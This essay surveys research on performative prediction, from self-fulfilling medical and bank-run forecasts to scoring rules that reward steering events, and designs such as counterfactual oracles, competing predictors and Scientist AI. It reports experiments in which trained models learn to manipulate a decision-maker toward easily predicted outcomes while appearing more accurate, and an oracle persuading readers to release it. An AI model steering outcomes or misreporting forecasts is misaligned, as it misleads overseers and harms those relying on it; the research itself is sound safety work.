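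Researchers know much more about stable models than about optimal ones. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that an institution can check stability using only the data it gets after deploying its model. To check optimality, it would have to know how people would have reacted to every other model it could have deployed. The basic theory also assumes that people react to each new model as if it were the first, which is a poor assumption for depositors who have lived through a panic. Some later work drops it. Practical guidance is even less developed. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) reviewed 84 works and concluded that practitioners had no straightforward way to judge how severe the problem was in a given case. They propose a framework for doing so.

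Institutions may settle for stability because it is the easier property to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces give no reason to doubt it.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people react to them. For example, a road might jam whenever the published chance of a jam is below 50% and stay clear otherwise, so that no single forecast is correct. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each morning to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%, the road will jam on about half of the days, and anyone who rounds the forecasts to the nearest percent will find them calibrated.

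These forecasts are also useless to drivers, who see about 50% every day even though the published number determines whether the road jams. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration tests while "explaining none of the variance" in outcomes. An observer who looked only at the data might well conclude that the forecaster was excellent and had no influence on traffic.

### Errors without error signals

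King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, identify four elements of a self-fulfilling prophecy:

1. Somebody treats the prediction as credible. The reason may have little to do with evidence; it could be the predictor's reputation, or a procedure that requires staff to use the number.
2. Somebody employs the prediction, by acting on it or by feeding it into another calculation.
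3. The situation is sensitive to that use.
4. The predicted outcome comes about because of it.

In Merton's story, a depositor who believed the rumour but left her money in the bank would have supplied only the first element, and would not have harmed the bank.

The third element can involve the event itself or only its measurement. If a police department sends extra patrols to a street because software predicts crime there, the officers will probably record more offences, even if everyone on the street behaves as before.

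King and Mertens use policing to show why self-fulfilling predictions are hard to correct. They imagine two captains whose faulty software predicts crime hotspots essentially at random. One captain sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots, so her officers record more crime there, and at the end of the month the software appears to work. The other captain uses the predictions only to share out difficult shifts fairly, without changing how heavily her officers patrol any area. Her crime figures don't match the predictions, so she discovers that something is wrong.

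### When a prognosis decides the treatment

Doctors face the same problem with patients in a coma. Neurological tests point to a poor outcome, the doctors withdraw life support, and the patient dies. King and Mertens note that this can happen without anyone being confused about the situation or wanting the patient to die. The team may understand that the prognosis will decide the treatment, but the prediction counts as correct whether or not the patient could have recovered. If developers later train a model on such records, it may predict death for similar patients with more confidence than the evidence supports.

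Fybish and Susnjak contrast models that predict death with models that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. When a model predicts a high risk of readmission, staff arrange follow-up care. If the care works, the patient stays at home and the prediction looks wrong. A model whose predictions led doctors to give up on patients could therefore score higher for accuracy than one whose predictions helped keep them well.

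Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) argue in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this kind of harm can occur even when the model is accurate and the policy looks reasonable. In their example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with late-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

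With invented figures for 100 patients in each group, the result might look like this:

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everybody | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Hospital follows the model | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

AUC is a standard measure of how well a model tells two groups apart. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model's AUC goes up under the new policy, even though twenty more patients die.

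A calibration check would detect a problem at first, since the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% of them survive. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if the hospital's treatment decisions stay the same, or change only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Continued calibration after deployment therefore suggests that the model has not changed patients' outcomes.

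Institutions usually respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. A model refitted on the new records would forecast 60% and 20%, the hospital would go on treating the same patients, and the forecasts would exactly match the outcomes in every later check. The retrained model is performatively stable, but 20 more of every 200 patients would die than under the old policy.

Falling accuracy can be equally misleading. Suppose a model sorts patients into high-risk and low-risk groups, and that without treatment 30% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would have a heart attack. A drug lowers the high-risk group's rate to 10%. Once doctors prescribe it to everyone in that group, both groups have heart attacks at the same rate, and the model's AUC drops to 0.5, no better than guessing. A hospital that withdrew models whenever their accuracy fell would withdraw this one, even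 though its accuracy fell because doctors used its predictions to prevent heart attacks.

High measured accuracy therefore does not show that a predictor is harmless. A rise in AUC can accompany benefit or harm, depending on whom doctors treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. The formal results of van Amsterdam and colleagues cover only one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating everybody or nobody, but in their simulations harmful self-fulfilling prophecies arose without extreme treatment effects.

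They recommend a trial that randomly gives only some caregivers access to the model and compares how the two groups' patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would find about 80 survivors per 200 patients with the model and 100 without it, and nobody would have to check the model's forecasts to see the difference.

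## Does rewarding accuracy give a predictor a reason to steer events?

The radiotherapy model changed which patients survived, although nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so. A developer who uses the usual methods to grade a model on accuracy may accidentally reward it for steering events as well as for learning.

### Grading a forecast

A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, provided the forecast doesn't affect the event. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score is a kind of loss. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

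If the true probability of rain is $q$ and the forecaster announces $p$, her expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and is zero when $p=q$. The term $q(1-q)$ measures how unpredictable the weather is. It is 0.25 when rain has a 50% chance, and zero when the outcome is certain. A weather forecaster can't change $q$, so she can improve her expected score only by bringing $p$ closer to $q$.

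*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect the events they predict. McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person who wants the forecast could influence the event.

### The bank's forecaster under the Brier score

Now suppose someone uses the Brier score to grade the forecaster whose announcements could start a bank run. Announcing $p$ changes the chance of failure to $f(p)$, so her expected loss becomes

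$$(p-f(p))^2+f(p)\,(1-f(p)).$$

She can now do something about both terms.

| Announced chance of failure | Actual chance of failure | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.097 |
| 15% | 15% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 97% | 90% | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

At 15% her forecast is exactly right, but she can still improve her score. If she lowers the forecast by one percentage point, the inaccuracy term rises by about 0.00002, but depositors become calmer, which reduces the unpredictability term by about 0.004. Her score keeps improving as she lowers the forecast to about 3%.

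A forecast of 97% earns the same score, even though it makes the bank nine times as likely to fail. The two forecasts tie only because of the numbers chosen here. If a full panic made failure 95% likely instead of 90%, her best announcement would be about 98.5%, with an expected loss of about 0.05, roughly half the lowest loss she could achieve by keeping depositors calm. The Brier score depends on how certain the result was, regardless of whether the bank fails or survives.

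### Would a better scoring rule help?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just particular ones such as the Brier score. Under a strictly proper rule, an honest forecast scores better than any other when the forecaster can't influence the event. For each such rule, they proved that there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-consistent but another scores better. This can happen even when a one-point change in the forecast moves the event's probability by less than a point.

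They also showed that such situations are typical. If one draws the event's reaction to the forecast at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no self-consistent forecast gets the best score, leaving aside forecasts that completely rule out an outcome. The holiday traffic forecast is an exception because its self-consistent value, 50%, also gets the best Brier score. But if the road jammed on 70% of unforecast mornings instead of 80%, the self-consistent forecast would be 44% and the best-scoring one 45%.

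The incentive can be small, as that one-point gap shows. For the Brier score with two outcomes, a bound from Oesterheld and colleagues implies that the best-scoring forecast misstates the probability by no more than the slope of the reaction multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. At the bank's 3% forecast, the slope is 0.15 and the distance is 47 percentage points, which allows a misstatement of 7 points, the gap between 3% and 10%. If each point in the forecast moves the event's probability by only a fiftieth of a point, the misstatement can't exceed one percentage point. Most forecasts probably have less influence than that, but a system that millions of people consult and trust could have much more.

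The size of the distortion depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster heavily when something she called nearly impossible happens, the best-scoring calm announcement for the bank is about 6.5%, at which the actual chance of failure is about 11%. The log score matters in practice because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, it is the loss developers use to train large language models, with the sign reversed.

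For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the event reacts to the forecast can write a rule that keeps the misstatement as small as they like. But such a rule must penalise errors near some probabilities vastly more than errors near others, as if a human expert could earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. A model trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties were small. The rule would also still favour either the lowest or the highest self-consistent forecast, which in the bank example means a forecast of either calm or panic.

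With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misstatement arbitrarily small. Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions. On average, the best-scoring forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. These were toy reactions, so the result mostly shows that the problem doesn't depend on a contrived example.

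Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached the same conclusion for yes-or-no events. But Chan also models audits of the expert, and in that setting a simple class of scoring rules discourages manipulation.

### When the forecast picks the option

The forecaster's problem in the bank example arose because depositors reacted to the forecast. One remedy is to ask about each possible reaction separately, using *conditional forecasts*, which predict what will follow if a given option is chosen. Because each question specifies what people will do, the answer can't change that. But someone still has to choose among the options, and the forecasts influence that choice.

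Suppose a manager can carry out only one of two projects. She asks a predictor how likely each is to succeed, chooses the one with the higher forecast, and scores that forecast once she sees the result. She can't score the other forecast because she never carries out that project. The true chance of success is 50% for project A and 10% for project B.

If the predictor reports honestly, she takes A, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.25. If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, she takes B, and its expected loss is 0.09. Only the forecast for A is false, and nobody will test it. The forecast for B is true, so an auditor comparing forecasts with results over many such choices would find that projects given a 10% chance of success succeed 10% of the time.

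Honest reporting would have scored best if A's true chance of success had been 95%, because A would have been both the better project and the more predictable one. At 80%, misreporting would again score better. Under the Brier score, the predictor expects to score best when the manager chooses the project whose chance of success is furthest from 50% in either direction. A manager who relies on such a predictor is therefore safest with routine projects and most vulnerable to misreporting when her best option is a gamble.

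Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that this defect is general. When a decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that a single predictor will forecast honestly, or therefore that the decision-maker will choose correctly. A symmetric rule scores a forecast only on the probabilities it gave to the outcomes, regardless of what those outcomes are. Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this restriction matters for AI because a rule that treated good outcomes differently from bad ones would require someone to specify which outcomes are good, and avoiding that task was much of the appeal of an oracle.

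Hudson gives a medical example in which no forecast can be right. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model forecasts 90%, they get the care and only 20% of them die. If it forecasts 20%, they don't get the care and 90% die. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, because the patients then don't get the extra care, 90% of them die, and the forecast is off by only 20 points.

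Asking the model for two conditional forecasts doesn't protect the patients. If it honestly reports a 90% risk of death without extra care and 20% with it, the unit gives the care, and the model's expected Brier loss is 0.16. If it reports 90% without the care and slightly more than 90% with it, the care looks useless and the unit withholds it. The model's expected loss then falls to 0.09, and 70 more of every 100 such patients die.

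Inviting more experts may not help either. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a market in which each expert earns money by improving on the previous forecast. In their example, the current forecasts give an investment in solar energy a 2/3 chance of making a profit and an investment in wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she says so, the company invests in wind, her solar forecast is never scored, and she earns nothing. If she also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, even though she believes wind is the better investment, and she can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

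### Trying the option that looks worse

The false forecasts improve the predictor's score because nobody tests them. Chen and colleagues show that, to remove this incentive, the decision-maker must give every option some chance of being tried and divide the score for the option she tries by the probability she had given that option.

Suppose the manager takes the better-looking project 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. Lying about A would still have a lower expected loss than honesty, about 0.11 compared with 0.24, because the manager would seldom carry out A and discover the lie. Dividing each loss by the probability of choosing that project makes a loss on the 5% option count twenty times. Honesty then has an expected loss of 0.34 and the lie 0.54, the same as if the manager had carried out both projects and graded both forecasts.

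Chen and colleagues compare her to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the rest. Students have no reason to neglect any question if each one might be graded and the rarely graded ones carry proportionally more weight.

The drawback is that the manager must sometimes choose the worse option on purpose. With a 5% chance of choosing B, her success rate falls from 50% to 48%, which a business might accept. The intensive care unit, however, would have to withhold useful care from some patients at random. In theory, the probability of taking the worse option can be tiny, but then almost all of the incentive comes from very rare trials with very large penalties. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option, and that a machine learning system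 would need an enormous amount of data to learn from such rare trials.

The proof requires only that experts believe every option has some chance of being chosen, so the manager need not fix the exact odds in advance. But she must be willing to choose even the terrible option, because an expert who knows she never would has no reason to describe it truthfully.

The decision-maker can avoid the randomness by asking one expert to recommend an option and paying the expert according to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. Chen and colleagues show that this works for a broad class of preferences. But the decision-maker has to put a value on every outcome, and training a system on such payments would make it an agent.

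### The same loss can train two different forecasters

The scoring rule and the world determine which forecast scores best. A trained model might never produce that forecast, because training does not compare every possible forecast and keep the best one.

Imagine two developers who both use the Brier score to train a model on a long series of banks like the one above. One keeps retraining the model on the failures that follow its published forecasts, and treats those failures as given. As before, the model settles at 15% or 85%, never at 3%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar results for several training methods that hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast. The model ends up honest, and which self-consistent forecast it reaches depends on factors such as its starting point, not on which forecast scores best. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* covers the same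 group of methods.

The other developer has the model try slightly different announcements for different banks and reinforces whichever ones had the lowest loss. This is how reinforcement learning works, with a system repeating whatever earned a high reward. The losses reflect the depositors' reactions, so lower announcements score better, and this model gradually moves from 15% to 3%. An inspector who read only the loss function would therefore learn little about whether either model had a reason to steer.

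*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this difference. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve the model's performance. It is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behaviour is too hard to learn. The incentive to announce 3% is present for both developers, but the first developer's method hides it.

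### How a hidden incentive can come to light

Hudson lists four ways a model might come to steer events without being deliberately trained on the effects of its forecasts. The model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Selection other than gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its loss, might favour models that steer. A model might learn only from historical data and then generalise badly to a setting it can influence. Or developers might build powerful models without gradient-based updates.

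Krueger and colleagues tested selection directly. In one experiment, a model had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But if the model's forecast for one of the numbers was above 0.5, the other number stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. A bad forecast in one round would therefore improve the model's score in the next.

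Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never sacrificed accuracy for an easier task later. The experimenters then added population-based training, keeping the loss function the same. This method trains many copies of a model side by side and at intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the models often did make the sacrifice. A copy that had given up some accuracy earlier had an easier task by the time of the comparison, so it looked like a strong performer and the method duplicated it. More frequent comparisons made this more common.

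A related experiment used a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The experimenters set the learner to count only the current round, so it should always have defected, and simple learners did. Population-based training again led to the long-term behaviour, which here was cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method with no population or selection, did the same in three out of five runs, and those learners kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

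A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to receive the benefit of its earlier cooperation while cooperating again, and its estimates wrongly attribute that benefit to the current move. Telling a system to ignore the future therefore doesn't ensure that it will behave as if it does.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article makes a reader more interested in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see tend to leave. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and made readers' interests drift faster and further. The audience also changed faster and typically ended up with only one type of reader. The experimenters built the simulation so that any recommender would shift readers somewhat, but population-based training increased the shift only for recommenders that were more than 60%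 accurate. Less accurate ones shifted readers less than recommenders trained without it. Moving the learners between separate copies of the environment nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well here.

Customers can also do the selecting, and Hudson lists economic competition as a possible pressure. If bank regulators keep whichever forecasting firm has the best Brier score, a firm whose model announces 3% will beat one whose model announces an honest 15%, even if nobody at either firm has thought about depositors. The regulators could catch this by checking calibration, since 10% of the first firm's "3%" banks would fail. A hospital that chose between models by their AUC after deployment would likewise favour the harmful radiotherapy model.

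### What if the model only ever saw the past?

Many predictors are never trained under conditions like those in these experiments. Developers train them on records of events that ended before the model existed, so no forecast made in training can change an outcome. Steering therefore never lowers the model's loss, and gradient descent does not reinforce it. This argument probably holds for most flood models and credit scores now in use, at least until someone retrains or selects them on outcomes that their forecasts have affected.

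If the training data contain no case in which a forecast affected its outcome, they can't determine how the model will behave in the first such case, because several quite different behaviors would have fit the data equally well. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe this problem in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

Suppose a model learned from thousands of banks, 20% of which failed, and nobody had announced anything about any of them. Developers then publish the model's forecast for a new bank.

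| What the model learned to do | What it announces | What happens to the bank | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast as though nobody will hear | 20% | Fails with probability 18% | 0.150 |
| Give a forecast that stays true once people hear it | 15% or 85% | Fails with probability 15% or 85% | 0.125 |
| Give the forecast with the best expected score | 3% or 97% | Fails with probability 10% or 90% | 0.097 |

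On the old records, all three models would predict 20% and have a loss of 0.16, so a developer could not tell them apart by testing them on more old records.

Forecasting as though nobody will hear is the simplest habit for training to produce. To find the best-scoring forecast, a model has to represent its own announcement as something it can vary, work out how people would respond to each version, and compare the scores. Training on historical data never rewards these steps, so a narrow model seems unlikely to learn them. This is less certain for a general-purpose model that has read a great deal about forecasts, markets and machines like itself, and has, for other reasons, learned to plan.

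Hudson and Treutlein are less reassured. They think it would be ideal for safety if a model ignored its forecasts' effects entirely, but that this is unlikely to happen by default and nobody yet knows how to train for it reliably. They find it at least plausible that models will by default treat each forecast separately, without sacrificing one to improve another. That would rule out the bait in the experiment with two random numbers, but it wouldn't stop a model from announcing 3% for the bank, because the reward for doing so comes from that same forecast.

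### The Predict-O-Matic

The AI researcher Abram Demski explored this question in a short story about a forecasting machine called the Predict-O-Matic. As *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* summarises it, the machine's makers supposedly want only accuracy, but it starts to interfere with the world in ways they didn't intend. Stocks rise when it forecasts that they will, and people vote based on its predictions. Over time, it pushes the world towards being more predictable.

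Much of the argument about the story concerns whether such a machine would have to recognise itself. A predictor might model the world as containing a metal box that issues forecasts, yet not recognise those forecasts as its own. It would then have no reason to choose its answers for their effects. But training tends to favour simple models, and a model that used the same machinery to make forecasts and to represent the box would be simpler than one that stored everything twice.

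A predictor may also arrive at self-fulfilling forecasts without recognising them as its own. Suppose it has learned from experience that the box's forecasts come true. When it tries to describe a plausible future, that future includes the box's next forecast. Any future in which the box is wrong looks implausible, so the predictor revises its description until the forecast and the outcome agree, which in the bank example happens at 15%, 50% or 85%.

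Ordinary use can have the same effect. Suppose a man often asks the machine what he will do and tends to do what it predicts. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern and makes more confident predictions, and he becomes more regular still. They settle into a self-consistent routine that neither was aiming for.

These routes don't lead to the best-scoring forecast of 3% or 97%, so they involve less steering than a search would. Still, a machine that arrives at 85% by accident does nearly as much damage to the bank as one that selects 97% for its score. But unlike an accidental process, a search for the best score tends to find the most extreme result available. This is why Hudson repeats an old worst case, in which a very powerful predictor brings about human extinction because dead people are easier to predict than living ones. To do that, a system would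 need enormous influence, and it would have to search over its own forecasts and select them for expected accuracy. Training a model to be accurate does not by itself ensure any of these three conditions.

### Teaching a model to steer

Hudson also tested whether neural networks would learn to manipulate a decision when training allowed it. In a simulated environment, a decision-maker chose among eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A model forecast the outcomes of every action, and the decision-maker was more likely to take actions whose forecasts rated well under her randomly generated preferences. Only the forecast for the action she took affected the model's loss.

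Hudson deliberately built in the incentive to steer. Each training step accounted for how changing the forecasts would change the decision-maker's choice, which ordinary training on historical data does not do. The experiment therefore tests whether a network will learn to steer when training rewards it, and provides little evidence about how often commercial training rewards steering.

The models learned to influence the decision-maker towards actions that were easy to predict, so their forecasts became very accurate for the actions she took. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply. At about the same point, her results stopped improving, while those of decision-makers with models trained to remain honest kept getting better. Anyone who monitored only the scored forecasts would have seen the worse models become more accurate than the honest ones.

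The habit also reinforced itself. Once a model's forecast for some action was badly wrong, its score would have dropped if the decision-maker had taken that action, so training pushed the model to steer her away from it. With the action not taken, training no longer pushed the model to correct the forecast.

In another experiment, Hudson tried to train steering out of models that had already learned it. Blocking the training signal that ran through the decision-maker's choice, which amounts to training on historical data alone, reduced steering. Scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other for accuracy reduced it faster and further, and the decision-maker's results improved as steering declined.

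## Can a predictor be built with no stake in what its answers cause?

Hudson's last experiment weakened a steering tendency that the models had already learned. Four proposals try to prevent such a tendency from forming. Each changes the scoring, the training or the form of the answer so that a system either gains nothing from the events its forecasts cause or cannot influence which events they cause.

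The bank is a useful test for all of them. It has a 20% chance of failing without an announcement. The self-consistent forecasts are 15%, 50% and 85%, but forecasts of 3% and 97% get the best Brier scores.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a worst case in which an oracle has unlimited intelligence and at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release it, giving it the highest possible reward. An oracle that selects answers for their reward would give that answer. People could remove the reward for escaping by switching the oracle off before reading anything, but this would also remove the reward for accuracy.

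Their *counterfactual oracle* gets around this with a lottery:

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle records an answer.
2. With some small probability, a random draw hides the answer from everyone for good. They call this an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic process waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule.
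4. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

If $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ the answer and $S$ the scoring rule, the reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle earns the most by reporting the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads its answer. Whenever there are readers to persuade, the reward is already fixed at zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which no causal path runs from the actual world to the reward.

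This oracle would announce 20% for the bank, and the true chance would then be 18%. The error would be much larger for the holiday road, where a forecast of 80% leads to an actual chance of 32%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke observed the same gap when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6, and the network would have had to forecast 10.5 to be correct. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody read, but not on the ones people read, because those companies' profits were still 30% above the forecast.

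So the oracle accurately describes what would happen if nobody read its answer, but reading the answer changes the situation. This is Heitzig's objection to counterfactual questions in general. It is strong for a driver choosing a route and much weaker for a town asking about floods, because the town needs to know what will happen if it does nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want to stop its predictions from coming true.

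The lottery also has drawbacks. If it hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and 1,000 people go without an answer. Somebody also has to produce the outcomes used to grade the hidden answers. For example, an oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors still test the treatment when the answer is erased. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model that the system uses for planning, so no real answer is lost. The answers then presumably depend more on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them.

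Using more than one oracle creates a harder problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that after an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Two agencies could easily break this rule without noticing. Suppose each runs its own oracle for the same kind of bank, with its own lottery. When one lottery hides a forecast, depositors usually still see the other agency's. If both oracles start by forecasting a 20% chance of failure, each learns from banks that fail 18% of the time, then 17%, and both forecasts drift to the self-consistent 15%. Neither oracle then predicts what would happen without forecasts. A shared lottery would prevent this, but the agencies would have to know about each other.

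*Problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, expresses doubt that the design rules out all manipulation, or that adding it to another kind of system would make that system safer. The guarantee does apply only to a system that selects answers for this particular reward. If training had left the system with some other goal, the lottery would not affect that goal.

### Making two predictors compete

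Hudson's proposal lets people read every forecast and changes what the forecasts earn. Two predictors each forecast the result of every option. The decision-maker picks an option, and each predictor's score is its own result minus its rival's. If the chosen option has a true chance $q$ of success, and the predictors gave it $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first one's expected net loss under the Brier score is

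$$\big[(p_1-q)^2+q(1-q)\big]-\big[(p_2-q)^2+q(1-q)\big]=(p_1-q)^2-(p_2-q)^2.$$

The term for unpredictability, which had made steering pay, is the same for both predictors and cancels out.

In the earlier example, the manager chose project B, with a 10% chance of success, because a single predictor had reported 5% for project A instead of the true 50%. Suppose she instead consults two predictors, counts only the more favourable forecast for each project, and chooses the project that looks best. If both report 5% for A, she chooses B and they tie. But either could do better by reporting 50% for A, because she would then choose A and that predictor would outscore the other by 0.20. Exaggeration also fails, because a predictor that reported 90% for B would get B chosen and lose by 0.64 to one that reported the true 10%. When both report the true probabilities, neither can gain by changing its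 forecasts.

Hudson proves this in general. With two or more predictors, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker gets the option she likes best, so the patients in the intensive care example would get the extra care. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule has this property, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

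The options have to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecast can still influence what she orders there. A list of every dish at every restaurant is long, but Hudson shows that she can search it by repeatedly halving it, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

The proof assumes that both predictors know the same true probabilities, that they reach an equilibrium, and that the manager sticks to her decision rule. The first assumption matters most. Suppose B's true chance is 45%, and the second predictor honestly but wrongly puts it at 5%. The first predictor can announce 51%, which leads the manager to take B instead of A. It then wins easily because its forecast is off by 6 points and its rival's by 40. The manager ends up with the worse project because the rival's forecast was least accurate there. The same tactic discourages large lies about options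 that the manager is going to reject, but it punishes honest mistakes just as hard.

Hudson considers unequal information less worrying when both predictors come from one model, and tested this in the simulation with eight actions. In one version, a network competed against a frozen copy of itself that gave identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts. Both versions kept the network from learning to steer, even though the training otherwise rewarded it. The result held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the decision rule and the number of predictors. However, the differences between forecasts were small and random, so the experiment does not show what would happen if one predictor had much more information than the other about a particular option.

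In the bank example, a regulator could treat each possible announcement as an option and privately ask both predictors what risk would follow. She would learn that announcing a 15% risk leads to a 15% risk, announcing 85% leads to 85%, and announcing 0% leads to 10%. Honest predictions would therefore show her how much she could lower the risk by lying to depositors.

### A predictor trained on a fixed record

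Both designs so far are for a system that selects its answers to get the best score, and they arrange the scoring so that this does little harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system that doesn't select its answers to bring about any result. The central component of their design, *Scientist AI*, is a neural network called the Predictor.

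Ordinary language models learn by imitating text, much of which expresses people's goals. Bengio and colleagues suspect that models pick up these goals too, and that later training on users' approval makes the problem worse. Their first step is therefore to relabel the data. They label direct measurements, outputs of computer programs and proved theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody made a claim, with the source and date. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data record that the website stated this in 2025, and the claim itself is treated as a hypothesis.

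The second step is to train the network to estimate how likely statements are, given all these records. The target is a Bayesian posterior, computed by starting with a broad range of causal explanations of the world, giving shorter ones more weight, and then reweighting each by how well it accounts for the data. Nobody can compute this exactly at such a scale, so the network approximates it. A component called the Explainer proposes hypotheses that bear on a question, and the network estimates how likely each one is. If the data record that someone claimed X, the hypotheses must include X itself. This is supposed to let people ask whether a drug works separately from asking what doctors say about it.

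The third step is *consequence-invariant training*, in which the real-world effects of a model's answers never influence which model the developers end up with. Developers may train the network to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but they may not reward it, adjust it, or prefer one saved version to another because of what its answers caused. Outcomes that follow a release can go into the data for a later model, but only as ordinary records. The regulators who kept whichever forecasting firm had the best score after publication would break the rule. Customers who chose among finished Predictors that way would, in effect, break it too, and a developer has little control over them.

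Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry, requiring that if two futures are equally likely under the starting assumptions, swapping them makes no difference to training. In one example, a marker starts at zero and moves left or right one step at a time. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance, so a predictor could steer the marker through its forecasts alone. But a predictor with the required symmetry can't drive the marker to position 5 from everywhere on the line, because any pull towards 5 needs an equal pull towards −5. It could still keep pulling the marker back to zero, because that behaviour is symmetric around zero. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained network will inevitably make asymmetric errors.

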